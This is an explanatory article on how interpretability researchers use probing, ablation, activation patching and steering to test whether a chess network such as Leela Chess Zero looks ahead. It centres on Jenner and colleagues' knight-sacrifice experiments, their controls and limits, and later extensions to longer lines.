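# Evidence for multi-step planning in neural networks from ablation and intervention tests

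## What the tests ask and how they work

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights. A person can read every weight and still not know how the network gets from an input to an output. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work this out by examining the numbers a network computes as it runs and, in many experiments, changing some of them to see what happens. One question they study is whether networks plan. Some networks choose moves in a game, or words in a line of verse, that only make sense given what comes several steps later, and researchers want to know how those later steps affect the choice.

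In a chess puzzle from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black has to take the knight, and White then moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. A network that receives only the current position plays the knight move. The question is whether it has worked out the rook move that follows, or whether the position just resembles others in which giving up a knight won.

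### Why good play cannot settle it

Chess programs usually plan by combining search, which tries out moves and replies, with an estimate of how good each resulting position is. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the strongest engines, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, as pairing a neural network's evaluations with search. No experiment is needed to show that such an engine looks ahead, because its programmers built in the search, but it is unclear whether the network looks ahead on its own. Leela's policy network, which gives a probability for each legal move in a position, still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without a search program.

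A rating like that is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how the network chooses its moves. Many good chess moves follow recognisable patterns. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, is often strong, and Jenner and colleagues point out that a network could learn to favour forks from their geometry alone. Enough patterns of this kind, learned from many games, might produce very strong play. Harder puzzles make this explanation less plausible but can't rule it out, because the patterns could always be subtler than the experimenter supposed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that several quite different mechanisms can fit the same record of inputs and outputs equally well.

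Behaviour that suggests planning more strongly has the same problem. Some networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban solve more levels when given extra time to compute before their first action, as a planner would be expected to. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) consider this only a partial answer to whether the networks plan, because some other mechanism might produce the same improvement. They therefore examined the network's internal workings, as Jenner and colleagues did.

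### Look-ahead, search, planning and pattern matching

A move here means one turn by one player (a ply, in chess terms), so the rook's move to h4 is the puzzle's 3rd, after the knight's and the pawn's.

Pattern matching is using learned regularities in the current input to choose an action, without working out its consequences. Look-ahead is using information about later moves or outcomes to choose the current move, and it may follow only a single line of play. Search is look-ahead that compares several possible lines. Planning is forming a sequence of future actions, evaluating it by its predicted consequences and acting on it, which is close to the definition Bush and colleagues adopt.

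Not all authors use the words this way. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead and say they did not test for search. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a language model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes that word and shapes the words leading up to it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats planning as a broad term and narrows it to two facets, horizon (how far ahead the model plans) and branch awareness (whether it also takes alternatives into account).

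The four terms cover different parts of a range. In the knight sacrifice example, a network at one end might have learned that a knight on g6 tends to win against a king in a certain corner, and its internal state would contain nothing about rooks. A little further along, the learned pattern might also include the rook move, but the network would not check that the move works. Further still, the network might compute that the rook can reach h4 and that the king then has no escape, which is look-ahead along one line. If it did the same for alternative first moves and compared the results, that would be search. A single network could do all of these in different positions, or use patterns to propose a line and look-ahead to check it.

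### Inside a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Most of the networks in this field are transformers, which divide their input into positions. In a language model the positions are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words; in Leela's policy network they are the 64 squares of the board. For every position the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and a series of layers updates it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update as

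z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the list after layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention contributes, and m_l is the contribution of a small sub-network, the MLP, that works on each position separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of positions which sets how much flows from one to the other. Leela's network has 15 layers with 24 heads in each. Information in it can flow between squares in either direction, whereas in the usual kind of language model it flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

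After the last layer, the network computes a score, or logit, for each possible move or next token, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. An activation is any number or list of numbers computed along the way. Experimenters can save activations, and all the intervention tests rely on overwriting them in the middle of a pass and letting the remaining layers continue from the altered state.

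### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations. To probe for the third move of a chess puzzle, a researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each position with the third move in the best line. The researcher trains the probe to predict the label from the activations, keeping the network's weights fixed, and then tests the probe on positions left out of its training.

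High accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but a powerful enough probe may have computed the answer itself from other information there. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the inputs random labels, which the network would not be expected to represent, and training the same kind of probe on those. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points, and its 90% would be very weak evidence that the network represents the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, the probe may have relied on something irrelevant.

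The more serious problem is that even a selective probe cannot show whether a network uses the information it encodes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from the simplest of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations used at the start of training. When the researchers started with random ones instead, accuracy for that type of network fell to about 60%.

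A probe may be able to predict a model's later steps even when the model isn't planning them. Those steps are often predictable from the present input, and whatever is predictable from the input may also be readable from the activations. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but continuing the series takes no planning.

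### Ablation, patching and steering

Interventions test what a network uses to produce its output. The simplest is ablation, also called knockout. The researcher runs the network on an input, sets the output of one component to zero, lets the rest of the pass finish, and compares the result with an untouched run. If the network becomes less likely to give the right answer, the component mattered for that input.

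Ablating a component can show that it matters, but it is harder to tell what it matters for. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations represent that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component does damage if the component handles any of these facts. Setting a component's activations to zero is also an arbitrary choice, and some experimenters prefer to substitute their average over many inputs.

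Activation patching, a more exact test, replaces an activation with the one the network computes on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-specialists, describes it as three forward passes. The first runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The second runs "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The third runs the Colosseum prompt again with a single activation, at one layer and one position, swapped for its Eiffel Tower counterpart. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the swapped activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The two prompts share the same language and form, so the test does not pick out components that deal only with those. Researchers repeat the swap across layers and positions to map where the network carries the distinguishing information.

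The direction of the swap determines what the test shows. The clean input is the one of interest, and the corrupted input is its altered partner. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run shows which of them are enough to restore the right answer, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run shows which ones the network needs to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B. If the answer requires both, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either is enough, restoring either one works, but corrupting A alone does nothing because B is intact. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a component that contributes to the answer. Jenner and colleagues patch corrupted activations into clean runs, so their chess results concern which activations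 the network needs.

Steering pushes behaviour towards a predicted result by adding a chosen direction to the activations or by scaling up a feature, which is a direction or unit that stands for one recognisable concept. The direction often comes from a probe. For example, if a probe has learned which direction in the activations indicates that a box is about to go left, the experimenter adds that direction to see whether the box goes left. Success is good evidence that later layers respond to the direction, but weaker evidence that the network normally relies on it, especially when the change to the activations is large. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

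### Measuring the effect in log-odds

An intervention rarely changes a network's decision, so researchers need a measure of partial effects. The chess work uses the log-odds reduction, which is how far the log-odds of the correct move fall after the intervention. If the network gives that move probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)).

Suppose the network starts at 50%, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. Reducing the log-odds by 1.5 multiplies the odds by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, which gives a probability of about 18%. If the network starts at 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and the same reduction brings them to about 2 to 1, or 67%.

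| Probability before | Probability after a log-odds reduction of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2% |
| 50% | about 18% |
| 90% | about 67% |
| 99% | about 96% |

A network that initially gives the correct move a 90% probability would still play it after this intervention, but one that starts at 50% very likely would not. A reported reduction of 1.5 therefore measures the size of the intervention's effect, and readers also need the starting probability to know whether the network's choice changed.

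This awkward unit is preferable because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits depend on that sum in a mostly linear way. A component therefore tends to shift a logit by a fairly steady amount, whatever the other components do. By contrast, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They recommend the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a chosen wrong answer's. With only two options, this equals the log-odds of the right answer. With many legal moves, the log-odds compare the right move with all the others combined.

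Measuring probability can also miss a component's effect entirely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for harmful attention heads, meaning those that work against the right answer, in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In their corrupted runs the right answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. They missed one head known to be harmful when they measured probability, but found it when they measured logit difference.

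### How interventions mislead

What patching can find depends on the choice of corrupted input. Patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from its Italian translation locates the parts of the model that deal with language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with landmarks. In chess, patching from a board that differs wildly from the original would show effects across much of the network and reveal nothing specific about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore searched for small changes to the board that change the strong network's choice of move but barely affect a weaker network's, reasoning that such changes would have little effect on shallow patterns.

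The results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the input. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and compared swapping the key words for similar ones with adding random noise to them. The peak in the middle layers' importance was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 small normally place 0.58 of their attention on Mary, the right answer. Under noise they place 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John, so the mechanism under study had partly broken down. Zhang and Nanda raise the same concern about ablation, which also feeds later layers values they may never have received in training.

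Patching reduces this risk but does not remove it. Grant and colleagues prove this with an example in which a network's natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius r. If a patched state takes its first coordinate from a point at the disc's right-hand edge and its second from a point at the top, it lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, even though both source points were natural. Often this does no harm, because the difference does not affect later layers. It is harmful when the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

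Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to test how serious the problem can get. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so a success that depends on them is false. One method they tested trains its own intervention to produce the desired answer. When they trained it on a pronoun task with readily visible pathways in place, those pathways accounted for most of the shift toward that answer in 81–100% of its successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on abnormal activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one deliberately restricted version of the trained method on a grammar task. Their detector is unreliable when every individual unit stays within its normal range, so the low figures don't rule out false successes. The risk still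 seems greatest when an algorithm has optimised the intervention to succeed, and much lower for a plain swap between two similar, natural inputs.

Other components can also compensate for an ablated one. McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that a later attention layer sometimes increased its own contribution to the answer, which they call the Hydra effect. According to a figure cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, this backup restores about 70% of the lost contribution. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, while a large effect is one that remains despite any compensation.

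### Controls

A network that assigns 90% probability to the right move has more room to get worse than to improve, so nearly any damage will lower that move's log-odds. The drop is informative when compared with the effect of the same kind of damage elsewhere in the network. Jenner and colleagues repeat their interventions on other squares and in other heads to test whether those on the squares of future moves have a larger effect.

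For steering, the matching control is a random direction of about the same size. Bush and colleagues use one, and Hanna and Ameisen scale randomly selected features for comparison with the ones they believe represent a planned word. This control matters because random directions have done as well as carefully trained ones at several tasks, including editing a model's behaviour, according to work by Korznikov and colleagues cited in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026).

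Untrained networks provide a third comparison. The "dead salmon" paper takes its title from a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead fish in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain responses, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar artefact in a language model with random weights. A simple probe for whether film reviews were favourable did better than chance, though the model had learned nothing, so beating chance is not enough to show that a network has learned something. When Jenner and colleagues probed for the 3rd move, they got 92% from the trained chess network and 15% from a randomly initialised copy, and their finding rests on the gap between the two. Bush and colleagues compare their probes with ones given the raw puzzle board, to test how much a probe could work out without the network.

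None of these comparisons alone can distinguish look-ahead from pattern matching. An untrained network has no learned patterns either, so outperforming it shows that the information came from training, but not how the network arrives at it. A random square is a fair control for general damage, but a pattern matcher might also store something important on h4.

### What a case for planning must show

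To show that a network plans, researchers first need evidence that it represents future steps, which probes can provide when compared with the right baselines. Researchers must then show that these representations affect the present choice. Ablation, patching and steering can all test this, and the evidence is strongest when their results agree, because the methods fail in different ways. Finally, researchers must show that the future steps affect the choice because of their consequences. For example, if a chess network sacrifices a knight to prepare a rook move, its representation of the rook move should favour the sacrifice because the rook move gives checkmate, not because the two moves often occur together in won games.

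This last requirement is the hardest to test. One approach is to change what the later step leads to while leaving most of the position alone. For example, adding a black bishop that guards h4 means the sacrifice merely loses a knight. A network that evaluates the line should now give the knight move a low probability, while one that matches a crude pattern should still play it. But a richer pattern could include the bishop, so a single altered position can't show which kind of network it is. The evidence that the network evaluates the line is stronger if the alterations are varied and unlike anything in the training data. It is stronger still if blocking the information about what follows the rook move, while leaving the rook move itself in place, removes the preference for the sacrifice.

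## Patching the squares of future moves in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues combined probing, ablation and activation patching on a single chess network, and later studies of look-ahead in chess build on their results. Their running example is a puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can checkmate on h4.

### The network and its training

Leela Chess Zero normally chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. A neural network guides the search. Its policy head scores the legal moves, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The two heads share the same 15 layers, and the network has 109 million parameters (learned weights), about as many as GPT-2 small. Jenner and colleagues ran the network without the search, so every move in their experiments comes from a single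 forward pass.

Each of the 64 squares has its own residual stream of 768 numbers. The input for a square records which piece stands there and whether it belongs to the player to move, along with general facts such as castling rights. It also records which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network does not have to learn the geometry of chess from games. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). The score for the knight sacrifice therefore comes from the knight's starting square and g6. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves the same way, which would put information about the rook's move on d4, where the rook starts, or on h4, where it lands.

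The released network takes earlier positions from the game as input, along with the current board. Altering a board for a patching experiment would therefore require inventing a matching history, so the researchers trained the network a little further until it played equally well from the current board alone.

Although the network ran without search in these experiments, it had learned from search. Its developers trained it on games that an earlier Leela network had played with tree search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the training target for the policy head as the share of visits that the search gave each move. If N(a) is the number of times the search tried move a from the current position, the target is

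π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b)

and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to π. If the search spent 800 of 1,000 visits on the knight sacrifice, the target for that move is 80%. A search visits a move more often when the positions that follow it turn out well, so the targets depend on later moves. But they contain only the final shares and none of the lines that the search explored. Training therefore rewards the network for reaching the search's conclusion by any means, whether it works out the line or recognises the kind of position in which the search tends to favour a sacrifice.

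### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they collected positions where simple patterns were likely to fail. They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each puzzle only one move keeps the player's advantage, and Lichess supplies the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides, which had at least three moves in every puzzle they used. To judge difficulty they used Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

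- Little Demon 2 gives none of the player's own moves in the principal variation more than 10% probability.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply, the 2nd move, at least 50%.

So in the example puzzle, the small network struggles to find the knight and rook moves, Leela finds both, and the pawn capture between them is easy to predict.

The conditions on Leela and on the opponent's reply let the researchers know which squares to examine. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and if the opponent had two good replies, the 3rd move would depend on which one was played. The conditions also mean that the best 3rd move is always the one Leela would play on reaching that position, so the experiments cannot distinguish a representation of the best move from a prediction of the network's own behaviour.

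Only about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met the conditions, mainly because the small network could already solve many of the others. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria and kept 23,601 puzzles before studying solutions that the network finds and then overrides.

Jenner and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles, and they report that they did not tune the thresholds on their experimental results. However, the idea of filtering with a weaker network came from early results. In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that the team first tested ordinary tactical puzzles and got noisy results, often with small effects. Discarding the puzzles that the weaker network could solve immediately made the results cleaner. This was reasonable, because an easy puzzle gives a network little need to look ahead. But the reported effects therefore come from positions selected to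 make look-ahead matter, and they are probably much larger than in ordinary play.

### Choosing the corrupted boards

Patching also requires an altered version of each puzzle, with a small change that affects Leela's output but hardly affects a weaker network's. The researchers again used Little Demon 2 as the weaker network, which let them find such changes automatically.

For each puzzle, their program generated a few hundred candidate boards by adding one pawn, removing one pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if the change brought Leela's probability for the original best move below 10% and lowered the small network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. That limit allows only a small drop in probability, for example from 10% to about 8%. The program also rejected boards that were clearly better for the player, because these often just offer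 a new winning move, such as capturing a misplaced queen. From the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

In the example puzzle, the altered square is h6, between h4 and Black's king. A piece there blocks the checkmate, so the sacrifice only loses a knight. Leela's preference for the knight move drops sharply, while the small network's barely changes.

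This procedure picks out whatever allows Leela to outperform Little Demon 2. That might be look-ahead, but it could also be subtler patterns that Little Demon 2 is too small to learn, since Leela has about 280 times as many parameters.

### Patching one square at a time

The main experiment patches activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle has 960 possible patches.

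In the example, the most important square changes across the layers. In the early layers it is h6, because the two input boards differ only there. In the last layers it is g6, because the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from that square. Anyone who knew the architecture could have predicted both results. In the middle layers the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

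The input for h4 is the same on both boards. If h4's activations differ by the middle layers, the difference must come from h6 through attention, either directly or by way of other squares. By then the network has combined information about the obstruction on h6 with what it stores on h4, and its preference for the knight sacrifice depends on the result.

The pattern holds on average across the whole dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of the 3rd move reduces the log-odds of the correct 1st move by a mean of 1.88 (plus or minus 0.04). That would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

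As a control, the researchers patched the 61 other squares, leaving out the altered one and the 1st move's target. They took the largest effect in each puzzle and averaged these maxima over all the puzzles. In layer 10 the result was 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because the principal variation determines the 3rd-move square in advance, while the control uses whichever of the 61 squares matters most in each puzzle. General damage from swapping activations can't explain the gap, and it would be surprising if the square where a piece lands two moves later were so important for reasons unrelated to that move.

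Patching the squares of the opponent's move had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles. They also point out that removing information about the opponent's best reply, such as the pawn capture on g6, would not make the network rate the first move, here the knight move, any lower.

The design of the test may also help explain the missing effect. Patching can only remove information that differs between the two boards, and in the example Black still takes the knight when something stands on h6. The network could represent the capture the same way on both boards, and patching would then leave it intact. The missing effect is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the reply. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes can recover the opponent's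 moves from the same network even though patching the squares of those moves has little effect.

Patching the squares that pieces leave also had little effect, for both the first and third moves. Jenner and colleagues have no firm explanation for this either.

### A single connection from h4 to g6

If information about the rook move is stored at h4 in the middle layers, attention has to carry it to g6, where it can affect the score of the knight move. The researchers therefore patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

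With 64 squares, each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pairing of a sending square (the key) with a receiving square (the query). Jenner and colleagues noticed that in L12H12 the weight from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target, which in the example is the weight from h4 to g6, was often large. It was the largest of all the head's weights in 29.8% of the puzzles. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

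To test this, the researchers set that one weight to zero and left everything else unchanged. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the correct move's log-odds then fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. It is striking that a single weight matters this much in a network with about 1.5 million attention weights. The timing also fits the patching results, in which the 3rd move's target square is important around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target square dominates after layer 12.

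In most puzzles, though, the network loses less than 1.5 without this connection, and in many it probably loses very little. Other heads may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate, as McGrath and colleagues found in a language model. The experiment shows that the route exists and is sometimes crucial, but not how the information reaches the 1st move's square in the remaining puzzles.

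### Blocking the consequences of the rook move

A network might represent a future move without computing what the move achieves. To test whether the chess network computes this, Jenner and colleagues looked for attention heads that could compute the consequences of a piece being on its new square.

The researchers inspected attention patterns by hand and found many attention heads whose patterns closely match the moves of one kind of piece. In a knight head, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. The network seems to handle queen moves mostly through a combination of rook and bishop heads. The researchers left out pawns, which capture differently from how they move, and kings, which rarely make the first move in these puzzles.

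The experiment blocks information from leaving the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. In the example, it would set to zero every weight that sends information from h4 in the 29 rook heads, except the one leading back to d4, where the rook starts. The researchers kept that weight so that the network could still represent the rook's move itself. The network should lose the information that a rook on h4 attacks the king.

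This example only illustrates the method, because its line ends with the 3rd move. The researchers used puzzles with longer principal variations for the experiment, so that there would be later consequences to work out.

The log-odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation, because the effect depends on both the square and the type of piece.

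This test comes closer than any other in the paper to showing that a future move affects the present choice because of what it leads to. If the network had only learned that the knight move and the rook move tend to occur together, it should not need to compute what a rook on h4 attacks. However, the intervention removes more than 1,800 weights across the network rather than a single one, and Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that piece-movement heads probably also do simpler jobs unrelated to look-ahead. A network relying on a detailed learned pattern might also use rook heads to check whether h4 has a clear line to the king.

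Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions while measuring the log-odds of winning from the network's value head, and the results were similar. Patching L12H12, for example, lowered the log-odds by 0.49 on average. The network's evaluation of the position therefore drops when it loses information about the later move, as expected if that move is part of why the position is winning. However, the value and policy heads share almost all of their computation, so this is not independent confirmation of the policy results.

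### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that h4 matters, but they do not directly show that the network encodes the rook move there. To test for this encoding, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on the attention head L12H12. An attention head compares the activations of two squares to determine how much information flows between them, and the probe makes the same kind of comparison to predict the target square of the 3rd move.

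The probe works in two steps. It takes the target of the 1st move, t1, from the network's own output and gives every square y a probability of being the 3rd move's target, t3:

Pr(t3 = y | t1) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t1 + c )

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y after the layer being tested, and h_t1 is the corresponding list for the first move's target square. The learned matrices U and V compress each list to 32 numbers. Multiplying the compressed lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for the pair of squares. c is a learned bias, and the softmax runs over the 64 squares. The researchers call the probe bilinear because the formula multiplies one square's activations by another's.

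A separately trained part of the probe then looks for the square that the piece leaves, s3:

Pr(s3 = y | t3) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h_t3 + c′ )

For the example puzzle, the probe should start from g6 and identify h4, then start from h4 and identify d4. The second step receives the true t3 during training but uses the first step's prediction during testing.

The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. With an untrained copy of the network, accuracy was 15%. This is well above the 1 in 64 expected from guessing, presumably because even an untrained network passes along information about where the pieces stand.

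The 92% accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles. The filter kept only puzzles with a predictable reply and a single winning continuation, so the position largely determined the 3rd move. Accuracy would very likely be lower in positions with several reasonable lines, which might have no single 3rd move to find.

Jenner is also cautious about the probe. He told Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that he would be worried about any claim about how the network works if the probe were the only evidence. He considers the interventions more robust, but connecting them with look-ahead takes more interpretation. The two kinds of evidence therefore support each other.

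A steering experiment would have made the case for look-ahead much stronger if adding the probe's direction for a different 3rd move had made the network switch to the 1st move that prepares it. Jenner told Filan that the team had no result of this kind. Subtracting the probe's direction often made the network play worse, but so did other changes to the activations.

### What the paper does not claim

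All of these experiments follow a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network searches. Jenner's example of look-ahead without search is a network that examines one promising line and, if that line fails, falls back on a move that is usually safe. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but his evidence at the time was anecdotal. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a checkmate, intervening on either one left the network's evaluation high, while intervening on both made it drop. The team never tested this systematically because suitable puzzles are hard to find automatically in large numbers.

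The paper also doesn't explain how the network computes the future line. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might take each candidate first move and evaluate what could follow it. The experimental results would look much the same in both cases. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, report a case in a newer Leela network where they recovered the look-ahead pattern with a more complete chain of computation.

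Jenner and colleagues also do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Jenner says the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, though this is also an informal observation. He adds that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, each of which brings a small advantage. The results could therefore be correct for the selected puzzles but explain only a small part of the network's strength.

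### How the filter shapes the result

The filter also raised the share of puzzles whose 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, from 47% in the original collection to 83%. These are mostly sacrifices like the one on g6, where the opponent captures the piece that just moved. The small network probably fails especially often on sacrifices, so a filter based on its failures keeps many of them.

Jenner and colleagues reran their experiments separately on the two kinds of puzzle. The effects were generally much stronger when the squares coincided, but most of the results had the same overall pattern in the other 17%, about 3,800 puzzles. The exception was L12H12. In those puzzles, zeroing its weight from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target did less damage than zeroing its other 4,095 weights, the reverse of the main result. Patching the head also had a much smaller effect, and it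 may have a different function there. Cruz likewise found that L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the 1st move's square, and that no head stands out when the reply lands elsewhere.

When the 1st and 2nd moves both land on g6, information flowing from h4 to g6 might relate to the opponent's capture instead of the knight move. The researchers tested this on puzzles where the two moves land on separate squares. Blocking the flow in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target had an even smaller effect than blocking the flow to the 1st move's target. The researchers conclude that the 1st move's square is probably the one that matters, though both effects are small in these puzzles.

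The evidence for a specific route from the later move to the earlier one therefore comes mainly from sacrifices. The broader finding that the 3rd move's square is unusually important holds up better in other puzzles, and Cruz has since extended it to the 5th and 7th moves. Filtering with a weaker network does not show whether the information on the 3rd move's square comes from working out the line or from a very detailed learned pattern, which was the main objection in the comments on Jenner's post.

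### How large and how consistent the effects are

The effects vary widely around their averages. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they appear, but that they don't appear consistently. A small intervention often lowers the best move's probability from 50% or 60% to around 10%, and sometimes much lower, while an equally large change in a random part of the network does almost nothing. Yet some puzzles show practically no effect, even after filtering. Jenner and his colleagues examined some of these by hand and could often find a reason, but he accepted that these explanations perhaps shouldn't convince readers, and he called the inconsistency one of the main grounds for scepticism.

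An average effect of 1.88 can come from a network that depends heavily on the 3rd move in some puzzles and hardly at all in others. For example, if a quarter of the puzzles showed no effect, the rest would average about 2.5.

The network may look ahead even in puzzles where patching has no measurable effect. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always happens, because a mechanism is probably hard for a network to switch off completely from one position to the next. In many positions, simpler patterns may be enough to select the right move, so blocking the look-ahead changes nothing. The experiments can't test this guess, because they detect look-ahead only when the network's choice of move depends on it.

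## Longer lines, alternative lines and the pattern-recognition objection

Jenner and colleagues studied a single line of play up to its 3rd move. Cruz applied similar methods to the same network to study the 5th and 7th moves (the player's third and fourth turns), as well as positions where the network does not clearly favour one of two lines. The results extend the evidence for look-ahead, but they do not settle whether the network calculates these lines or recognises them as familiar patterns.

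### Labelling puzzles by their squares

Cruz sorts puzzles by the squares the pieces land on, because the network seems to handle some kinds of puzzle differently from others. Each new square gets the next unused number, and the label lists the numbers in order of play. In the knight sacrifice from the previous section, the knight lands on g6 (square 1), the pawn captures it there (square 1 again), and the rook lands on h4 (square 2), so the label is 112. If all three pieces had landed on different squares, it would be 123. The prefix M marks a line that leads to checkmate, and N marks one that does not. The knight sacrifice leads to checkmate, so its full label is M112.

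Longer lines have longer labels. In a puzzle labeled 11223, the player gives up a piece on one square, gives up another on a second square, and then moves to a third.

### The 5th and 7th moves

The 5-move puzzles come from the set Jenner and colleagues had filtered. Cruz patched the square of each later move and reported results for every puzzle type with at least 50 examples. Patching the 5th move's square usually made the network less likely to play the correct 1st move, but the size of the drop varied widely.

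| Puzzle type | What happens on the 3rd, 4th and 5th moves | Effect of patching the 5th move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Barely visible |

The 3rd move shows the same ranking. Patching its square has the largest effect in type 112 puzzles, a smaller one in type 123 and the smallest in type 122, where the player recaptures. Cruz concludes that the network may process the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves in similar ways. If so, this similarity matters more than the extra depth, because there is no obvious reason the ranking would be the same at both distances if the network had memorised each long tactic separately.

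However, Cruz derived the ranking from these same results, and it holds less well for the 7th move, where sacrifices no longer stand out from lines that use three different squares. A simpler possible explanation for recaptures ranking last is that, like the opponent's replies, they are often obvious, and the network may represent them the same way on both boards.

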